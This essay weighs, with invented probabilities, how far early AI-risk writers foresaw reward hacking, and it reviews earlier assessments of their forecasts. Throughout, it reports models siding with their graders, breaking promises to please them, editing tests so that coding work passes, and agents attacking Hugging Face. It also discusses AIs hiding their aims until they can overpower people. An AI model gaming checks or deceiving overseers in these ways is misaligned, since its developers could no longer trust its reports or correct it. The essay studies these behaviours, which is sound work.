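The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that the risk writers understood better than everyone else what training on reward does to a machine. The reader then learns that models exploit their graders. If the risk writers expected this with a probability of 0.95 and everyone else with 0.90, the odds rise by a factor of 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, and the reader's 20% becomes 21%. The finding adds little support for the view that the risk writers understood more, because everyone else expected it almost as strongly.

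The reader next considers the finding that models side with the grader when they believe the grader and the user want different things. If the risk writers gave this a probability of 0.7 and everyone else 0.3, the factor is about 2.3, and this finding alone would raise 20% to 37%. If models had sided with the user, the result would have counted against the writers. The factor would have been 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, and the 20% would have fallen to 10%.

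The risk writers disagreed with each other, which the single figure of 0.7 doesn't show. Tyler and Yampolskiy thought that reinforcement learning was especially likely to produce machines that care about reward, so they might have said 0.9. Yudkowsky guessed that AIs bred on tests would want to solve the problem in front of them, so he might have said 0.5. Everyone else's figure was 0.3. With these numbers, the finding favours Tyler and Yampolskiy over everyone else by a factor of 3, and over Yudkowsky by a factor of 1.8. It favours Yudkowsky over everyone else by a factor of only 1.7. Praising "the early writers" as a group therefore gives some of them credit for a result that counts against what they wrote.

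The late o3 checkpoint copied the grader's taste in coding style, broke or kept its promise depending on what it thought the grader rewarded, and followed a hint about odd and even numbers. These results all come from one training run of one model, so they shouldn't each count for the full factor of about 2.3, which would multiply the odds by 12.7 and take the reader from 20% to 76%. Once the reader knows about the coding style, both the risk writers and everyone else should expect the other two results. If the risk writers now give each of those a probability of 0.9 and everyone else gives each 0.8, each multiplies the odds by only about 1.1, and the reader ends up at 42%.

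Results from a different company's model would be stronger evidence. Kimi K2.5, one such model, showed almost no preference for the grader until Redwood Research trained it to hack. Even models from different companies are not fully independent, because they learn from much of the same text. That text probably includes the early writings on wireheading, so a model could behave as the writers predicted partly because it was trained on their predictions.

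### How scoring goes wrong

None of the early writers recorded probabilities like these, so anyone who scores them has to supply the numbers afterwards, and the choice of scorer can greatly affect the result. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, tested this on the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009. They split the predictions into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them in randomised order, counting a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. The volunteers called a statement true or weakly true in 42% of their judgements. Reviews that Kurzweil had commissioned gave him 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147.

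The volunteers had a fixed list of statements. Someone who starts with the attack on Hugging Face and searches the old texts for a resemblance will almost certainly find one, because those texts contain dozens of scenarios. A fair scorer would choose the passages before looking at the results, and include the ones that look bad. It may also be unclear what an author predicted, even in a famous passage. In the discussion of *Varieties of Doom*, an online essay, readers argued about whether Bostrom claims in his book that an AI would misunderstand its goals. One of them proposed considering the AI both early in training and as a finished superintelligence, since it might misunderstand its goals only early on.

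Broadening a term can also make a failed prediction look correct. Bostrom's 1997 post describes a machine that loses interest in its physics problem and in everything else except its own pleasure. A coding agent that edits a test and goes on to the next task doesn't fit that description. It confirms the post only if "wireheading" covers any kind of cheating, and under that definition the prediction adds nothing to Goodhart's law.

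Critics of the early writers can make the reverse mistake of counting a prediction as failed when its condition hasn't been met. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not defend their reward against OpenAI, but this doesn't refute Bostrom's 2014 claim, which is about an AI that nobody can stop. He shouldn't get credit for the claim either, because a prediction can never be shown wrong if its condition never holds.

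It is easy to give the early writers too much credit by forgetting their claims that failed. Garfinkel (2022) collected several of Yudkowsky's in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010, and he expected it to wipe out humanity by default. In 2001 he thought his own small team could build an AI that would surpass people, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate he pictured a few programmers in a basement whose insights would let an AI rewrite itself and transform the world with very little computing power. AI progress has instead depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data.

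Garfinkel admits that he picked unfavorable examples on purpose, and Yudkowsky was only about 20 when he made the first prediction. None of these forecasts concerns reward, so leaving them out of the table is fair, but they matter to anyone deciding how far to trust Yudkowsky's forecasts in general. Garfinkel also complains that Yudkowsky has never publicly taken these misses into account. Hibbard, by contrast, published a note about the error in his own proposal.

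### Four earlier assessments

Armstrong and colleagues also examined Omohundro's thesis and were nearly certain only of its weaker form, that AIs *could* develop such drives. Their main counterexample to the stronger form was people, who are intelligent and yet often don't try to become more rational or more powerful. They also doubted that an AI with inconsistent preferences would turn itself into a consistent maximiser. It might fear losing values that it couldn't yet describe, and its inconsistencies might do too little harm to be worth fixing. For example, someone who occasionally buys an unnecessary warranty has much less reason to change than Omohundro's circling traveller.

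They found the thesis more useful as a simplified model, like an economist's supply and demand curves. Designers could use it to explain how and why their own machine would behave differently. This seems right, and it is a better defence of Omohundro than matching each of his drives to a news story.

Their assessment has weaknesses too. A claim that something could happen is very hard to refute, so their near-certainty about it is worth little. They also saw support for such theses in the flawed easy solutions that critics kept proposing, though by their own account the theses' proponents found the flaws. The paper also thanks the Singularity Institute, which had since been renamed MIRI, for its support.

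Ben Garfinkel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, criticised the classic arguments in an interview by Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He supported work on AI safety but thought the arguments relied too much on vague concepts and toy thought experiments. He objected in particular to the inference that the AIs people build will probably be dangerous because most possible AIs would be. Most ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, he said, but that is no reason to expect planes with open windows. He thought the likely outcome depends on whether the process that produces the machine favours benign designs.

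He also pointed out that people can already train machines to do things that nobody can specify exactly, such as recognising faces, and asked why machines wouldn't learn human preferences in the same way. He expected that if progress was gradual, people would see minor versions of any safety problem before severe ones.

The point about minor versions has held up best. Models gamed coding tests openly for more than a year before the attack on Hugging Face, while Bostrom's patient AI would have given no such warning. Garfinkel was also right that machines would learn what people want, although Bostrom's argument allowed for that. The point about aeroplanes is sound, but it leaves open which behaviour training favours. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that the models they compared gamed their tasks more often after reinforcement learning, so that stage of training does not reliably favour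 benign behaviour. Garfinkel was criticising arguments, not scoring predictions, so the interview is weak evidence of who foresaw what.

Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, argued from present failures to future danger. One example is ChatGPT, which at the time could insist that 47 was larger than 64 and which users could easily lead into racist remarks. The other is the boat in CoastRunners. Dung argued that neither system lacked ability. For the boat, racing normally is easier than finding the perfect circle in a lagoon. Dung concluded that misalignment is hard to predict, hard to fix and the default result of machine learning, and that it will become more dangerous as systems become more capable.

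The claim about capability has some support, since Mythos 5.1 found hacks that older models had missed. But Dung chose the two cases because they had gone wrong, so they can't show what happens by default. Dung acknowledges that the cases are not exhaustive and gives two reasons for optimism: companies have less incentive to release a misaligned system because it is less useful, and a more capable model may learn more from human feedback.

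A more serious problem is that Dung uses "goal" loosely, to mean anything that helps predict a system's behaviour. In that sense the boat had the goal of scoring points. But Dung later discusses an AI that understands its situation and hides its aims until it can overpower people, and the boat is no evidence that training produces goals of that kind. Dung also expects a superintelligence to find every possible way to hack its reward. That doesn't follow from greater skill alone because, as Mallen and Shlegeris noted, models never try many of the hacks already available to them.

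A month after the attack on Hugging Face, Luke Muehlhauser (2026), a former director of MIRI, asked Claude to judge how well four texts from before 2015 had held up. He summarized both Bostrom's book and an essay Yudkowsky drafted in 2006 as mostly right about the general form of the problem but mostly wrong about the form of the technology. He wrote that some of Omohundro's drives had appeared, but in AIs unlike those Omohundro expected. Claude judged Yudkowsky both the most wrong and the most prescient participant in the fourth text, a 2013 conversation.

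These verdicts agree fairly well with the table, but they are weak evidence. Muehlhauser told Claude to check its own findings and said that he had not vetted them himself. The attack prompted the exercise, which encourages a search for resemblances, and "the shape of the problem" is too vague to be proved wrong. Muehlhauser also took part in the 2013 conversation, as did Dario Amodei, who now runs the company that makes Claude.

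AI graders may also be too generous. In *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*, an online discussion, someone took a prompt for grading Yudkowsky's predictions and swapped in the name of Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about current AI. Claude rated Marcus's predictions "Mostly True" overall. One trial doesn't prove much, but Muehlhauser's grades would mean more if Claude had graded the early writers' critics the same way.

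### Whom should a non-expert trust?

Dylan Matthews, a former journalist, attended a conference in 2015 where people talked constantly about AI risk, and wrote an article worrying that they had been carried away by speculation. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) says he was mistaken and now trusts those people much more, even when their predictions sound wild. He calls this a blunt rule and notes that they disagreed, and still disagree, about how dangerous AI is. They were right that AI would matter a great deal and improve quickly, but being right about that doesn't settle what a machine will do with its reward. One commenter added that *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* had introduced the public to dangerous AI long before. The early writers shouldn't get credit for ideas that were already familiar from films or economics.

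Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* describes an attempt to use people's short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run forecasts to believe. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) answered 172 questions, 38 of which now have known answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which experts had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. But accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with how likely people thought a catastrophe was.

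The test was limited, since many questions were about unlikely events or slow trends, and individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change. But it is hard to see how to run a much better test soon. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a field where feedback on accuracy is slow and proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

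One respondent to Garfinkel's essay argued that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that people with cleaner records have often just made no large claims. Garfinkel answered that an unusually original thinker's probability estimates don't necessarily deserve unusual weight. Both points seem right. It is therefore reasonable for a non-expert to take the early writers seriously about what might go wrong, since several of the problems they described did appear, but to trust them less about how likely a disaster is.

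Another commenter illustrated why the difference matters in practice by comparing two people deciding whether to fund protection against pandemics. Someone 99.99% sure that AI will kill everyone should think that the work matters in only one future in 10,000, while someone who puts the risk below 50% should discount it by less than half. Garfinkel and Yudkowsky could both have expected models to cheat on coding tests, but in 2022 Garfinkel put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, while Yudkowsky thought that disaster was virtually certain.

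Evidence about reward hacking can't settle that disagreement, as another invented example illustrates. Suppose a catastrophe requires that an AI has a harmful goal, that people fail to correct it before it becomes impossible to stop, and that it does become impossible to stop. If the evidence raises the probability of the harmful goal from 40% to 80%, the risk of catastrophe doubles. But if reasonable people put the chance of the other two steps together anywhere between 1% and 50%, their estimates of the total risk still range from 0.8% to 40%. A model that edits its tests while its developers can still retrain it is very weak evidence about those two steps.
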